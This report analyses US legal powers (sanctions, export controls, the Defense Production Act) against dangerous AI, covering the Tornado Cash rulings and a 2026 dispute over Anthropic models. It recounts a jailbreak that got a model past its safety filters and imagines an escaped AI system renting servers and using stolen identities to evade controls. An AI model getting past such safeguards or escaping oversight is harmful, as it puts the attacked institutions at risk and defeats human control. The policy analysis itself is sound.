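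Recognising the target is harder. A cloud company can compare a new customer's name and wallet with OFAC's list, but an AI system can create a new wallet in seconds. The law blocks all of a listed person's property, including wallets that OFAC hasn't found, but an exchange can act only on wallets it can connect to that person.

### Tornado Cash

*Van Loon* concerned OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's deposits. A user might deposit 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether, receive a secret key, and later use the key to withdraw the same amount to a new wallet. If a thousand people have used the pool, an observer will struggle to match deposits with withdrawals.

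Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum network, do all of this automatically. At first, the developers could change the programs that ran the pools. In 2020 they held an online ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently removed anyone's power to alter or delete those programs.

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash under the cyber emergency order. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals and others had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), noted that this was the first time OFAC had designated a software protocol that was not an entity. Three months after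 the first listing, OFAC replaced it with one that described Tornado Cash as an organisation and also relied on sanctions against North Korea.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote that IEEPA lets the President block only "property", and that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them.

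Willett followed *Loper Bright* and rejected the lower court's deference to OFAC's definition of property. He consulted dictionaries from around 1977 instead, which tied property to ownership. An owner can normally control a thing and keep other people from using it, but nobody could do either with these programs.

OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", so Willett also considered whether the programs were either. He concluded that they were not contracts, despite their name, because a contract needs two parties and nobody was on the other side. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can unplug it, while nobody could switch off the programs. He also thought they were tools for providing a service, not services themselves, partly because a service involves human effort.

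*Loper Bright* may not have changed the outcome. Willett found the meaning of "property" plain, and a court could have ruled on that basis even under *Chevron*. He also thought that OFAC lost under its own definition, so he avoided the harder question of how much weight that definition deserves. The government could still ask another court to give it more weight, because IEEPA expressly allows the President to issue "regulations prescribing definitions" and *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect that kind of express delegation.

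The ruling left open several other routes to sanctions. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or had an interest in the programs. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes these programs from ones that an operator can still change or disconnect, which OFAC may still be able to sanction. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The law firm Sidley, in its *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), called such defeats for OFAC rare and the ruling's formal effect narrow, but thought the court's reasoning slightly weakened OFAC's legal position.

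The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raised, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). Government lawyers told the Texas court about the removal in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025). According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, they argued that the case should end without a judgment because the removal gave the users everything they were entitled to.

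The users still wanted a judgment, and in April a judge found the designation unlawful (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). He also permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

A second lawsuit ended without settling the law. In October 2023 a federal judge in Florida upheld the sanctions on the grounds that Tornado Cash was an "association". An appeals court set that ruling aside in July 2025, after the Treasury had already lifted the sanctions (CryptoSlate, *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*).

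The sanctions had lasted more than two and a half years by then, so such a measure could be useful in an emergency even if it later lost in court. But they never stopped the software. Willett pointed out that anyone with an internet connection could still use it, including the North Korean hackers. Sanctions could make a mixer less useful by driving away law-abiding users, because it hides transactions by mixing those of many users.

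The Treasury also kept its sanctions on one of the developers, Roman Semenov, under the North Korea programme, and removed only the cyber order as a ground (OFAC, 2025). Prosecutors can also charge people who build or run such software with conspiracy to launder money, which, as Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* points out, avoids the argument about property.

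### What OFAC could list

An AI system on a rented server is easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because the host can switch off the machine. People can also own the server, the rental contract and the money in the system's wallet, so *Van Loon* is a weaker objection to blocking them than to blocking the AI system itself.

A larger difficulty is that OFAC sanctions persons, meaning individuals and entities. Its regulations define an entity as a company, association, group or other organisation. The Florida judge could treat Tornado Cash as an association because people had developed and governed it. An AI system running without people would have no members to form an association. The President could try to define "entity" to include autonomous software, but that wouldn't give the software a nationality, and IEEPA would still require a foreign interest in the property.

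| Possible target | Could OFAC list it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator | Yes, if the evidence meets an order's criteria | The operator may have lost control |
| American operator | Not under the cyber order as amended in 2025 | A new order would need a foreign threat and a foreign interest |
| Foreign server host | Yes, if it materially helped a covered attack | Its lawful customers would lose service too |
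| Wallet address | Yes, as an identifier for a listed person | The wallet may belong to nobody the law recognises |
| The AI system itself | Very doubtful | It is neither an individual nor an organisation |

Wallets are the most awkward case. OFAC often lists their addresses, but normally to identify a named person's property. If a foreign operator set up the escaped system, OFAC could name the operator and list the wallet under that name. If the operator was unknown, OFAC might describe an unidentified foreign person and hope to add the name later. If there was no operator, the government would have to find some other foreign interest in the money, such as a claim by a theft victim abroad.

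Foreign companies that host an AI system are much more familiar sanctions targets than the system itself. In February 2025 OFAC sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to a ransomware gang. A host that knew what its AI customer was doing would be a similar case. The case would be different for a large cloud company that had unknowingly rented one server to an AI system, and sanctioning it could cut off thousands of businesses that rely on it. Officials would probably threaten such a company with sanctions first, and that might be enough to make it drop the customer.

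OFAC can also sanction foreign AI developers without settling whether software is a person. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary threatened to sanction Chinese companies that make AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In October OFAC blocked the property of a Beijing venture capital fund under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, as listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). Such sanctions can cut a developer off from American customers and banks, but they can't remove weights it has already published.

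Congress has considered a more specific power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, would let the President use IEEPA to block the property of foreign entities that copy the abilities of closed American models by querying them without permission. Its sponsor offered an act of the same name in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The April bill would be of little use in the first days of an incident because it gives officials 180 days to identify the offenders. It also depends on finding a foreign person or organisation to punish.

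### Identity checks for cloud customers

Sanctions work better if cloud companies know who their customers are. President Trump ordered identity checks in January 2021 through Executive Order 13984, which relied on the cyber emergency declared in 2015. The order also called for a power to restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by customers in countries where hackers often used American cloud services. That power would let officials act against a group of suspicious accounts without first proving who controlled each one.

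The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required each cloud company to set up a customer identification programme and make sure its foreign resellers ran similar checks. As LawAI explains, companies would also have had to report foreign customers who could use their computing services to train an AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. President Biden had added that duty in his 2023 order on AI.

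The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, so four years after Trump's order, nobody was yet required to carry out the identity checks. Trump then rescinded Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, which preserved the authority to require identity checks.

Even a finished rule would have a weakness against an escaped AI system. The checks are aimed at foreign customers because IEEPA focuses on foreign interests. A cloud company would have to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign, but customers who convincingly claimed to be American would face less scrutiny. An AI system could pass as American with a stolen identity and a working payment card.

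## Whether export controls reach the use of an AI model

When a dangerous AI model belongs to an American company, export control law has two advantages over IEEPA. The President doesn't have to declare an emergency, and the government doesn't have to show that the threat came from abroad. But export controls apply to things a company sends or reveals to foreigners, and a customer who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated that use as an export, and Anthropic shut down two models before any court had considered whether the department was right.

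### What the law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the Commerce Department permanent power to control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, those controls had depended on emergencies declared under IEEPA, because Congress had let an earlier export law lapse. BIS uses the ECRA power to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of a jet engine.

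The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to almost everything in the United States and to American-made items anywhere in the world. They cover exporting an item from the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and transferring it to someone else within a foreign country. Most items need no licence. Sensitive items are on the Commerce Control List, which gives each a code and determines which destinations require a licence. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the code 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended user or use.

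An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an engineer it employs from India on a work visa, under the EAR this counts as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the designs there. The rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read), and it doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

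An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without changing the list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and often came before a public rule. Nvidia's letter of August 2022, for example, came about six weeks before the general restrictions on advanced chips.

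Because export controls are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, BIS can issue a binding rule without first asking for public comments, as it did in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A company also can't use that Act to argue that BIS ignored evidence or explained its decision poorly.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to the control list under the code 4E091. The E means that BIS classified them as technology. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the rule as a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the framework that Anthropic later proposed.

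Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the entry was still in the regulations when the department acted against Anthropic in June. BIS might have started enforcing it, but that would have restricted only transfers of weights, which ordinary customers never received.

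The 2025 rule left out models with published weights. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain the global distribution of such a model after its release. The EAR's general exclusion for published software also leaves these models out.

BIS could narrow that exclusion because it is in the agency's own regulations. BIS has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that let machines make gun parts. An exception for dangerous model weights could take effect without a comment period and stop an American developer from publishing its next model. Developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

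The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for its own models, since the exclusion also covers software that a company has distributed widely. That argument looks weak because the public could not download Fable 5, even though millions of people could send it questions.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked potentially harmful requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Reuters'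 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials about the new model. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a series of prompts that made Fable give restricted information about cyberattacks. AI researchers call this jailbreaking. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own AI models.

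Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. David Sacks later said that they had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him during one call that he was making a bad decision.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the requirement would last until further notice and that the letter explained how to apply for a licence. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had about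 90 minutes to comply.

The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

The shutdown cut off some people working on safety and security. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June.

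Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. Its technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

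The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. His letter set no criteria for that decision and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

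### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's first letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials gave reporters a broader explanation. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might happen within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but didn't learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

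Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a program and fix any flaws. Anthropic tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If a Chinese model could already produce these results, keeping Fable's results from Chinese intelligence would have achieved very little.

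These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report hadn't revealed a unique danger. They are weaker evidence that Fable was safe, because an attacker might have extended the technique to reach abilities the other models lacked. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. An administration official said other companies' models posed no comparable risk because none was more capable than Mythos. So the dispute was partly about whether to act on what a weakness had already exposed or on what it might expose later.

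Anthropic added a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Their view of the original safeguards is awkward for the government, because BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later pointed to the same centre when Congress asked who had assessed the risk. The government hasn't published the evidence that would show whether it had better reasons.

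Restricting foreigners was also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same prompts. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable would have stayed open to citizens and permanent residents in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect this information. A similar order in future might therefore disrupt far fewer people, but it would also leave a dangerous model available to more people.

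### Whether answering a prompt is an export

ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The June letter used similar terms. To see whether these terms cover a hosted model, suppose a user in Berlin asks Fable to find an error in a program. The request goes to a server in the United States, the model generates a reply, and the text goes back to Berlin. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control in such an exchange: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

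Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Sending a copy to Berlin would almost certainly be an export of technology or software, and giving a copy to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But a user in Berlin never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers the company needed to repair its safeguards.

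The model's answer does cross the border, and it could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. This theory supports restrictions on dangerous answers, but it is harder to apply to the whole model because most answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet formula, contain nothing that the EAR control. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate controlled answers from the rest. The letter didn't make that argument. It named the models, not their answers, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

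The theory that access alone is an export conflicts with BIS's own advice. BIS published advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the last, it said that a company doesn't export software by letting foreign customers use it online, as long as they don't download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly. In 2016 BIS added that technology isn't released merely because someone could see it.

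The advisory opinions dealt with particular facts, and BIS can change its interpretation. But courts give more weight to long-held interpretations, so a company could use the opinions as evidence against the June letter.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, access to the model provides part of what the weights contain.

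Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that computers run. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but the EAR still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also requires a great many prompts, so it is a reason to limit customers who send millions of them, but not a user abroad who sends only one.

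If answering a prompt isn't an export, Anthropic could arguably have kept both models running without breaking the order. The company read the letter as banning all access by foreigners and had about 90 minutes to decide. Few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on their own interpretation of "release".

### The two provisions behind the letter

Even if answering a prompt is an export, most exports don't need a licence. Commerce required a licence, citing section 744.22 of the EAR and a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

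Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the June letter applied to foreigners from every country, whatever they used the models for. The government could argue that people hide their location online, so an account registered in Germany might belong to a Chinese intelligence officer. That argument is reasonable for anonymous accounts while officials investigate, but much weaker for a customer whose identity Anthropic could confirm, such as a British hospital.

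Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on that ground has no precedent. A challenger would also have a simple argument, which is that the provision refers to "specific" exports and the letter covered all of them.

The ECRA provision is a better basis for a worldwide rule because it isn't limited to particular countries. It lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions telling a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

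Its weakness is procedural. ECRA requires several agencies to identify an emerging technology together, with a period for public comment, before the department controls it. BIS is generally exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, but this requirement still applies because it is in ECRA itself. Six days after the order, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

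At a House hearing in July, Kessler said that the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. His answer explains how BIS normally handles such letters, but not how Fable and Mythos became "emerging technology" under ECRA without the process that Congress prescribed.

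The government might argue that it completed that step in November 2018, when BIS named AI as one of 14 categories that might contain emerging technologies and invited public comments. But BIS was describing a broad field, more than seven years before the two models existed, and asking which technologies it should control. A court might reasonably expect a more definite decision.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could describe the dangerous abilities in technical terms and put models that have them in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for newly sensitive items. BIS used this category in January 2020 to control AI software that analyses satellite images. Listing models this way would cover every developer whose model met the description, which would answer much of the complaint about favouritism. However, it would not settle whether answering a prompt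 is an export.

A company with good objections could still lose in court. Because it could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, it would have to make a constitutional claim or show that BIS had acted outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a claim that an agency acted outside its powers succeeds only if the agency went entirely beyond them and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A company could argue that skipping the process for identifying emerging technology meets that standard. The government would reply that, at worst, BIS had misinterpreted an unclear word.

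### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the June order, the House voted 369–22 to give BIS power over remote access. The House was mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting time on advanced American chips, rather than about chatbots. BIS could stop a company from shipping the chips to China, but it generally couldn't stop a Chinese customer from using them over the internet in a data centre outside China. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" in such cases.

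The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control and license. Latham & Watkins explains that the term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to decide that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then write regulations on which items and customers need a licence. The Senate version refers to training AI models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

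The bill weakens the legal case for the June letter. If BIS needs a new law to control the rental of a chip, it is hard to see why it could already control a prompt sent to a model. Renting a chip lets someone run any program on it, which is more than getting an answer to a prompt.

But the comparison is imperfect, because a chip is a physical object that stays in the data centre, whereas technology is information, which a company can release by revealing it. The bill also shows only one chamber's view in January, and it was still awaiting action in a Senate committee in March.

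If the bill became law, the government would have a much stronger basis for cutting off foreign users of a hosted model, provided the model itself counted as a controlled item, but it would gain no power over American users.

In November 2026 BIS restricted some remote use without waiting for the bill. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The rule took effect the day it was published, before the 60-day comment period began.

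This rule controls what happens to the chips, so BIS didn't have to claim that remote access was itself an export. The same approach would do little about a hosted American model, because the rule applies only to chips that have left the United States, and companies such as Anthropic usually keep their weights on American servers.

### How the government has used the power since

BIS doesn't publish its is-informed letters, so outsiders can't be sure whether another AI company has received one. The clearest later use of the power has been as a threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next AI company submit a model for review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

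OpenAI had already cooperated by limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers on 26 June, which it described as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. No statute requires models more capable than Mythos to go through the government before release, but an administration official had said after the Anthropic order that any future ones would have to.

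The White House said in August that it had finished the review process but declined to publish it, although an official acknowledged that it wasn't classified. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts can't review government action they can't identify.

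Members of both parties have objected to governing AI by private letter. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of raising its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as BIS wanted. Kessler said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

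In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards and give companies a way to appeal. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but warned that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. According to their letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order. This is some evidence for their warning, but share prices can rise for many reasons.

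The senators also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model while threatening export controls. That question may matter more in practice than the meaning of "release". A developer that agrees to such a request never receives a formal order, so a court may have nothing to review.

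## Whether the Defense Production Act can forbid as well as compel

Unlike IEEPA and export controls, the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President act on an American company that serves only American customers, even if the threat doesn't come from abroad. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an AI system that was breaking into hospitals would probably qualify. But Congress wrote the Act to get goods and services delivered, so officials who wanted to stop a training run would have to show that the ban helped to supply something the national defence needed.

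### Priority orders and allocation

Section 101 of the DPA, *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President make a company accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

Agencies use the priority power routinely. They issued more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders between 2018 and 2024, according to a federal count cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

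Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 AI chips, and a developer is renting 8,000 of them for a training run. An escaped AI system is attacking hospitals, and the government needs 5,000 chips to run models that can find and repair the flaws the system exploits. A rated order would make the cloud company hand over its 2,000 idle chips and take another 3,000 from the training run. That would slow the run and might halt it, but the developer could look for replacement chips elsewhere. The government would also struggle to justify taking all 10,000 chips if it had no use for the other 5,000.

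The Act is harder to use against a developer that trains on its own chips. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that companies can normally reject a rated order for a service they don't perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that has never rented out computing could reject an order for it on that ground.

Allocation comes closer to a power to forbid. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop producing an item or using particular services or facilities. A directive could therefore reserve a whole data centre for defenders and bar its owner from training models there. But the regulations treat allocation as a remedy for shortages, to be used when priority orders would not meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy.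 The Act's declaration of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023), likewise describes diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes".

A training run can be dangerous even when chips are not scarce. In that case, the developer could argue that officials were using a rationing power to regulate safety. The government would reply that preventing an attack on hospitals promotes the national defence, and that Congress let the President allocate facilities on almost any conditions. Courts have had few chances to test such arguments, because Presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper.

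The Act contains one direct prohibition, in Section 102, which bars people from hoarding materials that the President has designated as scarce. President Trump used it for medical supplies in March 2020, and a President could designate AI chips in the same way. That might stop a company from stockpiling chips, but a developer using all its chips for training could argue that it was meeting an ordinary business need.

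### When the government can control the civilian market

In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress withdrew most of the President's power to control civilian markets under the DPA. The President can still control the general distribution of a material, but only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would threaten to disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

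Advanced AI chips could meet both conditions after a serious incident. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all needed computing at once, ordinary government purchases might leave other buyers with almost none, and rationing could do less harm. A model's weights are different because their owner can copy them almost for free. A President could hardly call the weights scarce to stop the public from getting them, although the computing needed to run the model might be scarce.

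An order against a single training run might not need these findings, since it would not control the "general distribution" of anything. An order restricting cloud computing might not need them either. In 1991 Congress added services to the things a President can allocate, but it did not change the findings requirement, which covers only "material". A court might still decide that controlling who can use the chips amounts to controlling the chips.

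A President can make the findings quickly. On 18 March 2020, five days after declaring an emergency over COVID-19, Trump found in a single sentence that health and medical resources, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the conditions. He also let the Health Secretary add other medical resources to the list. A President could make the same finding for AI chips on the day of an incident, but would need some evidence of a shortage to defend it in court.

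### Demanding information after an incident

Forcing a developer to disclose what happened is much easier than stopping its work. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand reports and records, inspect a company's property and take sworn testimony. If a model escaped, officials could ask for its test results, logs of its actions and a list of the accounts it used, and could question the engineers.

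Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the threat of prison might persuade its executives to comply.

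If a company asks for confidentiality, officials can't publish the information it provides unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it could prevent outsiders from checking the government's account of an incident.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives officials no power to suspend a model while they investigate. Another section lets the government ask a court to stop violations of the Act, so a judge could order a developer to produce its records. But training a model doesn't violate the Act unless the government has already issued a valid order forbidding it.

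### Protection for companies that comply

A company that follows a DPA order may have to break its contracts with other customers. In the earlier example, the cloud company took 3,000 chips away from a developer that had paid for them. The developer might lose millions of dollars if its training run failed.

Section 707 prevents the developer from recovering that money from the cloud company. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages or penalties resulting directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company can therefore obey within the hour, without waiting for its lawyers to decide whether the order is valid.

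Section 707 protects a company only when it is complying with a rule, regulation or order under the DPA. A company that drops a customer because an official asked it to over the phone probably couldn't rely on that protection. Officials who want cloud companies to act quickly therefore have a good reason to issue a written order, which would also give the affected customer something to challenge in court.

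| Power | Stop a training run | Reserve computing for defenders | Force disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (section 101) | Only by taking the computing it uses | Yes, from companies that rent out computing | No |
| Allocation (section 101) | Possibly, if there is a real shortage | Yes, though the power is largely untested | No |
| Information gathering (section 705) | No | No | Yes |
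| Liability shield (section 707) | Protects a company ordered to stop | Protects a cloud company from displaced customers | Protects a company ordered to disclose |

### Biden's reporting rule

In October 2023, President Biden used the DPA's information power in Executive Order 14110 to require AI developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to the government. Developers also had to report how they protected their models' weights and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

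Republicans called the requirement "overreach". Mehra and the National Taxpayers Union also thought it stretched a defence law to cover general AI policy. That objection has some force because section 705 requires the information to help the government administer or enforce the DPA itself. A test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, would have little to do with defence production.

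The government had a reasonable answer. In 2003 Congress stated that section 705 covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials can't judge that for AI without knowing which companies are training powerful models, what those models can do and whether a foreign government could steal them.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but section 705 didn't change, so a later President could restore the rule with another order. Without regular reports, officials investigating an incident might not know which developer to subpoena. Executive Order 14409 partly substitutes for these reports by letting developers share new models voluntarily.

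### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened on 24 February 2026 to use the DPA unless Anthropic accepted his terms by that Friday. In January, Hegseth had directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

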